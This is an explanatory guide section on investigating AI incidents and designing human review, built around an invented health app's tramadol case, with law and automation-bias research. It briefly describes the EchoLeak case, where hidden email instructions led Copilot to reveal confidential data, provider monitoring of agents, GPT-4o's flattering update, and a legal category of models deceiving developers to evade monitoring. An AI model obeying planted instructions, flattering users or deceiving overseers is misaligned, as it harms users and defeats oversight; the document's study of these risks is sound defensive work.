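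Running the assistant again is even less informative. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so to reproduce the reply the investigator would need the same prompt, random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice is). The medicine list would also have to time out again. If the second reply mentioned the sleeping tablet, that wouldn't show why the first one left it out.

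A new run is still useful for checking whether the current app would warn the next patient who sends that message.

### Starting from an OpenAI alert

An investigation can also start with an alert from the model's provider. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring looks for agents that may have misread their instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result.

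The developer receives a webhook that contains an alert identifier but none of the alert's details. The developer's server uses that identifier, not the webhook event's own identifier, to request the full alert. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, the full alert includes the request and response identifiers, the model, the time OpenAI created the alert, a category, a reason, and whether OpenAI registered a pause. It doesn't identify the tool call or the file involved, so the developer has to find those in its own records.

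Suppose the invented app's team uses an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to merge duplicate patient accounts overnight. At 03:12:31, OpenAI creates an alert in the category "potentially unintended destructive activity", with `request_paused` set to true. The team uses the response identifier to find fourteen merges in the app's tool log. Eleven finished before the alert. The other three finished after it because the app had already queued them, and the pause only blocked further work at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore tells developers whose request it has stopped to send no further actions for that conversation and not to retry automatically. Stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions, so the team has to check all fourteen merges.

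The alert also doesn't establish that any merge was wrong. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that a pause means the agent's actions are worth reviewing, not necessarily that it made a mistake. Someone who knows what the team asked for has to compare that request with the merges. In ChatGPT, the user can sometimes read the findings and let the agent continue, and the log should record that choice as a human action. In the API, a conversation that monitoring has stopped can't be resumed.

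The reason field is a description that OpenAI derives from the category, so an investigator who has the category learns almost nothing from it. In OpenAI's example, the category is "potentially_unintended_data_access" and the reason is "Potentially unintended data access." The field can also be empty, as it is for requests under zero data retention.

OpenAI states that alerts "do not provide a complete audit history". A request for an alert can return the same "not found" error whether the record is missing, incomplete or inaccessible with the developer's credentials. The team should therefore save each alert as soon as it retrieves it, and shouldn't treat a night without alerts as evidence that the agent behaved well.

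OpenAI has the model's reasoning and the app's team has the database, so neither company has the whole history of those merges. In a report on AI safety research with a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents' risks. They also note that responsibility for those risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

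### What an outside investigator would need

So far, the investigator has worked for the company that runs the app. An outsider, such as a regulator, needs more information because they don't know how the system works. Ezell and colleagues borrow aviation investigators' view that an accident results from a chain of causes, and they sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are choices in training and design, such as the training data, the standing instructions in the prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are conditions at the time, such as an unclear request, a tool that doesn't respond or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

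The tramadol case has a possible cause in each group. The app had no rule for an unavailable medicine list (system), the request for the list timed out (contextual), and the reply didn't include a question about what else the man was taking (cognitive). Fixing any of these might have prevented the harm, so an investigator who stopped at the timeout would miss two possible fixes.

To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers for three kinds of information. Some of it should go in the incident report, while the company keeps the more sensitive information until an investigator requests it.

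| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the other components, including filters and reasoning traces, with times and pseudonymous user and session identifiers |
| System information | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature and random seed | Training and evaluation documents, and a log of changes for each version |
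| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning traces.

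Even those traces might not settle the question, since the paper acknowledges that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. The example supports the case for keeping logs, but it doesn't test whether the framework leads investigators to the right cause, because the private records were unavailable.

Change logs matter because a problem can come from several changes combined. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused this in combination. An investigator who could see only the latest change would have been unlikely to find that cause.

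Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. They accept that storage costs and privacy limit log retention, and that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention.

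The invented app stores less than they recommend, because it discards the text of most allowed items. In the tramadol case, the daughter's screenshot made up for that. If the app kept all text from the medication screen for 30 days, it would hold about 3 million texts at any time, nearly all from people who did nothing wrong. The best argument for keeping them is the man's three earlier messages, which might have shown that he had been asking about the same tablets all week. The team could instead keep text only for items near the threshold on that screen, which would have covered all four of his messages.

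### Reporting deadlines

Some laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a company can't judge whether an event qualifies until it has at least roughly reconstructed what happened.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
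| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, which reproduces the EU Act's earlier text, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

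The European Commission's *Article 73* (text as amended to 27 July 2026) requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The periods in the table are maximums. The article gives no start date of its own, so a provider should check when the duty applies to its product.

If the invented app were a high-risk system under this rule, the man's two nights in hospital might count as serious harm to his health. The company learned of them on 14 October, so its report would be due no later than 29 October. Whether a causal link is reasonably likely would depend largely on the failed request for his medicine list. But if the app were itself a medical device under EU law, Article 73 would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The company would then have to check its reporting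 duties under the medical-device rules.

A company that uses the system (the deployer) may also have to report. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, including when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

The two American laws cover much rarer events. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

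- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

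A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The tramadol case is far from meeting this definition, and the app's team didn't train a frontier model. Good records matter most for the fourth kind of incident, since it may cause no injury or damage. A developer would have to compare what the model did with what the monitoring recorded.

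California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gave the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted text counts the days from the incident's discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's summary, notes that the act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with a federal one, so these deadlines could change.

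Most of these periods start when somebody learns relevant facts, not when the harm occurs. New York's 72 hours can start before an investigation reaches a conclusion, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The log of human actions is therefore also evidence, because it shows when staff first opened the case. All three laws allow a company to complete or amend its first report later, so it can report what its records contain and list the gaps within the deadline, then add its inferences once it has tested them.

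Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The invented app's team will want to add its rule for missing medicine lists immediately. That repair may not count as an investigation, but it is safer to preserve a working copy of the system as it was on 12 October and tell the authority about the change before making it.

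## Deciding when human review is warranted

Nobody on the hypothetical app's team read the reply about tramadol before the man took the tablets. A pharmacist might have asked what else he was taking. But the medication screen produces about 50,000 replies a day, and reading them all at two minutes each would take more than 200 full-time pharmacists. The team has to choose which decisions a person reviews, and whether the review happens before or after the patient sees the result.

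### What makes a surface high-risk

A high-risk surface is one where a wrong decision can cause serious or irreversible harm, or affect a person's rights. Six tests help a team find such surfaces. The table applies them to three invented examples: the app's two screens and an agent about to delete duplicate patient records.

| Test | Medication screen | General chat screen | Agent about to delete records |
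|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the worst plausible error? | Death or a hospital stay | Usually a poor answer, occasionally a missed crisis | A lost allergy note that leads to the wrong treatment |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not once the patient has taken the tablet | Usually, with a correction | Only from a backup |
| How vulnerable are the people affected? | Many are ill, in pain or confused | The same patients, mostly with milder concerns | They don't know that it is happening |
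| Does it affect their rights? | Seldom directly | Seldom, unless a block cuts off the service | Yes, they may lose access to their own records |
| How many people can one error reach? | One, unless a faulty rule repeats it | One, with the same exception | Hundreds with one command |
| How uncertain is the detector? | About 47% of flags are correct | About 9% of flags are correct | The only check compares names and birth dates |

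A bad answer on severity, reversibility or rights is enough to make a surface high-risk. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because a deadly error is unacceptable even if it affects only one person at a time. The harm is greater when users are vulnerable or many people are affected. Where the harm is serious, an uncertain detector is a reason not to let software decide alone. Uncertainty doesn't make a surface high-risk by itself, since a bad filter on a recipe page does little damage.

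By these tests, the medication screen and the agent are high-risk, and the general chat screen mostly isn't. However, patients don't always ask medication questions on the medication screen, and the question about a second sleeping tablet would not have triggered a notice in the general chat. The team could instead check for medication questions on every screen and apply the medication policy wherever it finds one.

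The term "high-risk" also has narrower meanings. The AI Act uses it for particular categories of system, and Anthropic's rules use it for a list of uses. A surface can be dangerous without meeting either definition.

### The expected cost of each choice

Once the team knows which surfaces are high-risk, it has to decide what to do with each item. Suppose an item is harmful with probability p. Delivering a harmful item causes a loss M, and blocking a harmless one causes a loss F. The team can measure both losses in money or on any other scale, as long as the scale is the same.

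If the app allows the item, it suffers the loss M with probability p. If it blocks the item, it suffers the loss F with probability 1 − p. A review costs c whatever the result, and the reviewer makes the wrong decision with probability e. A wrong decision leads to the loss M if the item was harmful and F if it was harmless. The expected costs are therefore:

**allow: pM**

**block: (1 − p)F**

**review: c + e[pM + (1 − p)F]**

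The app should choose whichever is lowest. The examples below use F = 10, c = 2 and e = 0.1. If the team sets M at 1,000, it considers one missed harm as bad as a hundred wrongful blocks, which might suit the medication screen. Setting M at 20 lowers that to two wrongful blocks, which might suit ordinary questions in the general chat.

| M | p | Allow | Block | Review | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
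| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 9.99 | 3.10 | Allow |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 9.90 | 3.99 | Review |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 150.00 | 8.50 | 17.85 | Block |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 9.90 | 3.01 | Allow |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 3.30 | Review |

An item with a 1% chance of harm needs a reviewer on one screen and not on the other. To find where the choice changes, set the cost of review equal to the cost of each alternative and solve for p. Review costs less than allowing when

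**p > (c + eF) / [(1 − e)M + eF]**

and less than blocking when

**p < [(1 − e)F − c] / [eM + (1 − e)F]**

Review is the best choice between about 0.3% and 6.4% when M is 1,000, and between about 16% and 64% when M is 20.

The formula blocks an item with a 15% chance of serious harm instead of sending it to a person because reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer who is wrong one time in ten would let through a tenth of the harmful items, and at M = 1,000 that is worse than blocking everything. If reviewers were wrong only one time in a hundred, review would be the best choice up to about a 40% chance of serious harm. A service with inaccurate reviewers should therefore block more on its most dangerous surfaces or improve its reviewers' accuracy.

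Review can also be too expensive to be worthwhile at any probability. It is never the cheapest option unless

**c < (1 − 2e) × MF / (M + F)**

For the medication screen, that limit is about 7.9. If reviewers were wrong half the time, the limit would be zero, because the app could do as well by tossing a coin.

The rule builds on one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. Chow let a program decline to classify an item, for a fixed penalty, when no answer was probable enough. If M and F are both 1 and the reviewer never errs, the formula above reduces to his "reject rule", which sends an item to a person whenever the likelier answer has a probability below 1 − c. A safety team also has to account for unequal losses and reviewers who make mistakes.

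The result depends heavily on M, which no detector can supply. About 8.5% of the invented app's flagged items that score 0.9 or less are harmful. Under the formula, the app blocks all of these items if M is 1,000, sends them to reviewers if M is 100, and allows them if M is 20. The team should record its values for M and F, and who approved them, with the policy version, because otherwise an investigator who sees a threshold of 0.50 won't know what trade-off it represents.

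### Calibration, delay and rights

The formula takes a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the items it scores at 0.4 are harmful. The tramadol message scored 0.41. With M at 1,000, using that score as p would mean blocking the message. But the message was one of the app's near-threshold items, and only 0.8% of those are harmful. With p at 0.8%, the message would go to a reviewer.

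The team can estimate p by grouping scores into bands, having people check a sample from each band, and counting how many were harmful. It needs separate estimates for each screen, and new ones whenever the detector changes. The 0.8% is an average over the whole app, so the figure for the medication screen may well be higher.

The formula also leaves out the time a review takes. A patient who asks at night whether she has taken too much can't wait forty minutes for a reviewer. The team can include the harm from waiting in c. In the medication example, c is 2, so if waiting adds 6, c becomes 8 and review is never the best choice. Immediately showing the app's fixed page of contact numbers reduces the harm from waiting. It also reduces F, since a wrongly blocked patient can still contact someone for help.

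The patient's loss of privacy is another part of c that is easy to leave out. Someone who wrote about her sleeping tablets in confidence loses some privacy when a stranger reads what she wrote, even if the stranger reaches the right decision.

The formula is least suited to handling rights. Because it adds up losses across everyone, a policy that wrongly blocks the same small group every day, such as patients who take methadone, could pass if the total stays low. A person may also have a legal right to human intervention, whether or not it is worth the money. The team should first rule out any option that would violate the law, a contract or a patient's rights, and use the formula only to choose among the remaining options.

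### When the reviewer should step in

Human review before delivery suits content that could do harm as soon as someone reads it, provided the reader can wait. For example, a pharmacist can review a written plan for reducing a patient's sleeping tablets over six weeks before the patient receives it. Someone in a live conversation usually can't wait, so the hypothetical app would show its fixed page first and add the pharmacist's answer later.

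Requiring human approval in advance makes sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo. An agent that wants to delete 400 duplicate records can wait until morning with little harm. The approver should see the actual records, including the ones the agent would keep, because a summary written by the agent could repeat any mistake it made. The approval should apply only to the list the approver saw. The app can store a hash of that list with the approval and block the deletion if the list has changed.

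Review afterwards is usually enough when people can still correct the harm or when it builds up over many messages. It suits most flagged items in the general chat and the random sample of allowed items. It doesn't protect the first patient, but the team may fix the policy before the next one asks.

Review on appeal can bring in facts the system lacked, such as a patient's explanation that her question about lethal doses was for a nursing exam. But appeals come only from people who know about the decision and have the energy to contest it, and hardly anyone appeals because the app let through content it should have blocked. A low number of appeals is therefore only weak evidence that a policy is fair, and it doesn't show that the policy catches harmful content.

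For agents, *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* proposes three levels of approval for security teams at financial companies.

| Tier | Kind of action | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible lookups, summaries and sorting of alerts | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment, draft notices to regulators, or actions that depend on the agent's confidence | An analyst's countersignature |
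| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, legally binding, or affect customers | Approval from a named person, with a recorded reason |

The paper's worked example is a suspicious email, apparently from a client, that requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the finding as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71, and proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so the case goes to Tier 2 and work stops until an analyst countersigns. But if the request was genuine, the hold would affect a customer, which is a Tier 3 criterion. A team that adopts the tiers needs a rule for actions that fit two of them, and using the higher tier is safer.

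In this design, an AI agent that coordinates the others chooses the tier based on the action's type, severity and reversibility, and the confidence in the finding. This is a weakness, because an agent that has misunderstood a deletion may also misjudge how serious it is. The invented app's team would use ordinary code to set a minimum tier for each tool, so that a permanent deletion always needs Tier 3 approval. The agent could raise the tier but not lower it.

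The design is untested. The planned test would compare the agent's choices with the correct tiers on prepared scenarios. The pass mark would be 0.9 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each tier equal weight. An agent could pass and still occasionally send an irreversible action to Tier 1. A team running such a test should count those errors separately and accept none on the prepared scenarios.

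The team can sometimes avoid needing approval by making the action reversible. Suppose one in a hundred of the agent's proposed deletions is wrong, and a permanent wrong deletion causes a loss of 1,000, so the formula favours review. If the app instead hides each deleted record for 30 days and lets staff restore it, the loss might fall to 20, and the formula would favour letting the agent proceed. This works only if someone would notice a missing record within 30 days, which might not happen for patients who use the app once a year.

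### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of developers

OpenAI recommends that developers have a person review outputs before anyone uses them in practice, wherever possible, and calls this especially critical in high-stakes domains and for computer code. It says reviewers should know the system's limitations and have whatever they need to verify an output, such as the original notes when checking a summary. The advice is general and doesn't define a high-stakes domain.

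Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires human review of AI recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or is used to carry out a decision. To be qualified, the reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, must also be told clearly that AI produced the recommendation.

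Anthropic announced the current version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a summary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the update would "clarify" its requirements for high-risk uses, but it also appears to widen them for some businesses. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, limited the requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit, and its list of high-risk uses includes screening and ranking job candidates, which usually happens inside a company.

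If the invented app's assistant ran on Claude, this policy would probably prohibit the way the medication screen works. The medical area covers recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a medication, including its dose. The assistant told one patient not to take a second sleeping tablet and advised a man against taking his late wife's tramadol, and no pharmacist had read either reply. The policy requires review before delivery, so the notice and the flag for later follow-up wouldn't satisfy it.

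General information is exempt unless the model applies it to the individual's circumstances, so the screen could still explain how tramadol works. The boundary is hard to draw in conversation. "Do not take another dose if you are unsure whether you took the first" is general information in a leaflet, but may be personal advice when it answers a question from someone who can't remember. If one in ten of the screen's replies were personal advice, pharmacists would have to review 5,000 a day. At two minutes each, that would take about 21 people working full time. The team could pay for this, restrict the assistant to general information, or send personal questions straight to a pharmacist.

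Where the law permits, Anthropic waives prior human review for some decisions that are entirely in the affected person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. A human reviewer must still check partial approvals and reduced payments. This protects people from wrongful refusals, while the insurer bears the cost of wrongful payments.

The record-deleting agent is high-risk by the six tests, but it seems to fall outside these requirements. It does not give advice in the listed areas. It also does not control equipment that could injure someone, for which Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the machine and stop it at any time. A team that reviewed only what a provider's list covers would let this agent run unsupervised, so the list is a minimum.

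### What the law requires

Three EU laws deal with human involvement in automated decisions. None contains a general requirement for a person to check every one.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | A system that people can understand, override and stop |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies |
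| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms, apart from most micro and small companies | Decisions on complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone |

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to 27 July 2026) is mostly about design. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers monitor the system, decide not to use it, stop it safely, interpret its output and reverse a result. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

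The article requires people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The organisation that uses a high-risk system also has a duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Article 14 applies from the same dates as the logging rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

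The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is already in force and doesn't depend on whether a system is on the AI Act's list. Under Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Organisations that rely on an exception must still protect the person's rights. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* gives the right to obtain human intervention as an example of such protection.

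Blocking one reply in the invented app probably has no legal or similarly significant effect, but closing the account of a patient who orders repeat prescriptions through the app might. If software alone closed such accounts, the team would have to qualify for one of the exceptions and give the patient a way to reach a person.

It can be hard to tell whether a decision is solely automated. A decision qualifies only if no human is involved in the decision-making process, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator. In the hiring system that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes, software scores and ranks applicants, then recruiters review a shortlist and make the final decision. But an applicant ranked 400th out of 500 may have lost the job without anyone reading the application, so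 there is a good argument that the decision about that person was solely automated. The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to the legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*, so a company there should check the new rules before relying on the older guidance.

The Digital Services Act applies only after a user complains. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires online platforms to give people at least six months to challenge, free of charge, decisions such as removing content or suspending an account. Online platforms are services that store information and spread it to the public at their users' request, so a private chat with a health assistant probably doesn't count. A public patients' forum in the same app would count if the company were large enough.

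Lawyers disagree about how much of each complaint a person must handle. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Griffin and Stallman argue that qualified staff need only supervise the complaint system as a whole. They point out that Article 20(6) refers to decisions taken "under the supervision" of staff, and that Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory introduction, requires human review of complaint-handling systems, not of individual complaints. They also expect that if a person had to look at every complaint, overworked moderators would approve whatever the software decided. They propose that experts study representative samples of decisions instead, and that anyone who loses a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a person.

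The practical argument is stronger than the legal one. Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, and the decisions it refers to are the reasoned answers sent to individual complainants. It is therefore more naturally read as requiring some human involvement in each answer, and a recital can't override an article. The essay's figures don't settle the matter either, because they show that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, but not how many complaints it received. Until a court decides, a platform that answers individual complaints with software alone is taking a legal risk, even if experts regularly check samples of the answers.

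## Running human review so that it changes decisions

The invented app's detectors flag 5,895 items a day. If a reviewer needs four minutes for each, reading them all takes 393 hours. At six productive hours a shift, the app needs 66 reviewers on duty every day, or about 93 employees who each work five days a week. Reviewing the 2,000 allowed items that the team also samples each day raises the number on duty to 88.

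If the medication screen produces a tenth of the flags, reviewing them takes about 7 of the 66 reviewers. But in the earlier example, half of all harmful items appeared on that screen, and it produced about 948 flags a day, enough to require 11 reviewers. A team of 7 could close only 630 a day, so the backlog would grow by 318 cases daily.

### When cases arrive faster than they close

With 66 reviewers, the app can close 5,940 cases a day, only 45 more than it receives. Suppose a detector update raises flags by 10% for one week. The reviewers fall about 545 cases behind each day and end the week with a backlog of about 3,800. Once flags return to normal, the reviewers need about twelve weeks to clear it.

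Queues also form when there is enough capacity on average, because cases arrive unevenly. Suppose one pharmacist covers the night shift and spends an average of four minutes on each case. In the simplest standard model, where arrivals and handling times both vary at random, the average wait is:

**wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)**

Here s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the shift that the pharmacist spends on cases. At 12 cases an hour, ρ is 80% and the average wait is 16 minutes. At 14 cases an hour, the wait is 56 minutes. At 15, the pharmacist has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. Trying to keep every reviewer fully occupied therefore makes patients wait longer.

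The invented app sorts its review queue by how soon a review stops being useful. Sorting by detector score would be wrong, because a score estimates how likely harm is, not how bad it would be. An insult that scores 0.95 can wait longer than a possible overdose that scores 0.35.

| Deadline | Cases in the invented app | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | A patient writes that they have taken too much, or threatens someone | Help may still arrive in time |
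| 4 hours | Withheld medication replies and locked accounts | The patient is waiting for an answer or a prescription |
| 2 days | Replies that the app delivered and flagged | The patient has read the reply, but staff can still correct it |
| 14 days | Sampled allowed items | The app deletes their text after 30 days |

Within each group, reviewers start with the case where they could still prevent the most expected harm. The team reserves staff for the 15-minute group so that many locked-account cases arriving at once can't delay the review of an overdose. Reviewers also spend a tenth of their time on the oldest cases in the slower groups, which they might otherwise never reach.

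If the team can't afford 66 reviewers, it has to leave some flags unread. It could review every flag from the medication screen and a random fifth of the rest, which would take 22 reviewers. About 360 harmful items a day from the other screens would go unread. The app should close the unread cases as "not reviewed", never as "cleared", and record the selection probability so that the team can estimate what it missed. Raising the thresholds until the staff can review every flag would have a similar effect, but the staffing shortage would look like a drop in harmful content in the records.

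### What the reviewer sees and may decide

A flagged sentence can mean something quite different when read in its conversation. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Her school's monitoring software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Her mother called the joke wrong and stupid, but said the context showed it was not a threat.

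OpenAI gives its reviewers the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. The invented app can't do this by default, because it discards the text of most allowed messages. So when it flags an item, it copies the previous twenty messages into the case and deletes them on the same schedule as the flagged text. The app stores more private text this way, but only where someone may need it to judge the case fairly.

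The evidence has to be kept until a reviewer can see it. Lurye reports that in Lawrence, Kansas, the software Gaggle flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. Automatic deletion had already removed the pictures from their Google Drives. Students who had backups on their own devices could show that the alarm was false. A system can withhold an item without deleting it, except where the law forbids keeping it.

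The reviewer also needs the text of the policy in force when the app made its decision. The reviewer has to judge both whether the app followed that policy and whether the result was good for the patient. In the tramadol case, the app followed its policy when it allowed a message that scored 0.41. A reviewer who could only mark the decision "correct" would have had nowhere to report that the policy had no rule for a missing medicine list.

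Reviewers in the invented app can release a withheld reply, remove a warning from an account's history, restore access, or escalate a case they can't resolve. Those powers matter more than the quality of their review screen. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gives officials little discretion when they think a message was a bad joke. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment".

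When a reviewer finishes, the app writes a new record and leaves the original unchanged. This one concerns the reply about the second sleeping tablet, and its values are invented:

```json
{
  "schema": "review-record/1.0",
  "review_id": "rev_2093",
  "decision_id": "dec_8f31",
  "reviewer": "pharmacist_07",
  "opened": "2026-10-06T15:08:31Z",
  "shown": ["reply", "conversation", "policy_text"],
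  "policy_version": "2026-09-22.1",
  "first_judgement": "harmless",
  "score_revealed": "2026-10-06T15:11:52Z",
  "final_judgement": "harmless",
  "action": "close_follow_up",
  "reason": "Advises against a second tablet. Gives no dose.",
  "closed": "2026-10-06T15:12:40Z"
}
```

The reviewer's reason has to refer to something in the text or the policy, because someone could write "agree with system" about any case without reading it.

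### Do reviewers simply approve the machine's answer?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people don't reliably protect others from an algorithm's mistakes, so requiring oversight gives a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green accepts that oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it worked, so the argument depends on evidence about how people behave after a machine has suggested an answer.

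Some of that evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups and asked them to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For one group, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other, although all the doctors had received training in AI.

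Wrong automated suggestions mislead experienced reviewers less often, but still too often to rely on experience alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 images. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

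Neither experiment involved content moderators. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain et al., 2025), people did a task closer to moderation, judging whether statements written by an AI were true. They relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

School officials in Lawrence, by contrast, often overruled the software. According to Lurye, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 about homework. But an alert about homework is easy to reject, and the figures don't show how well the officials handled difficult alerts.

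Whether reviewers drift towards approving or dismissing flags probably depends on which answer is usually right. In the invented app, only 15% of flags are correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 900 harmful items. Among the 600 items that score above 0.9, 75% are harmful, so approving every flag without reading it would usually be right.

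People also get worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener would. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading messages is a different task, but targets make up far less than 1% of the invented app's random sample of allowed items.

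### Checking the reviewers

The simplest remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing ingredients to swap in a meal. In one version, participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a team shouldn't choose its review screen by asking reviewers which they prefer.

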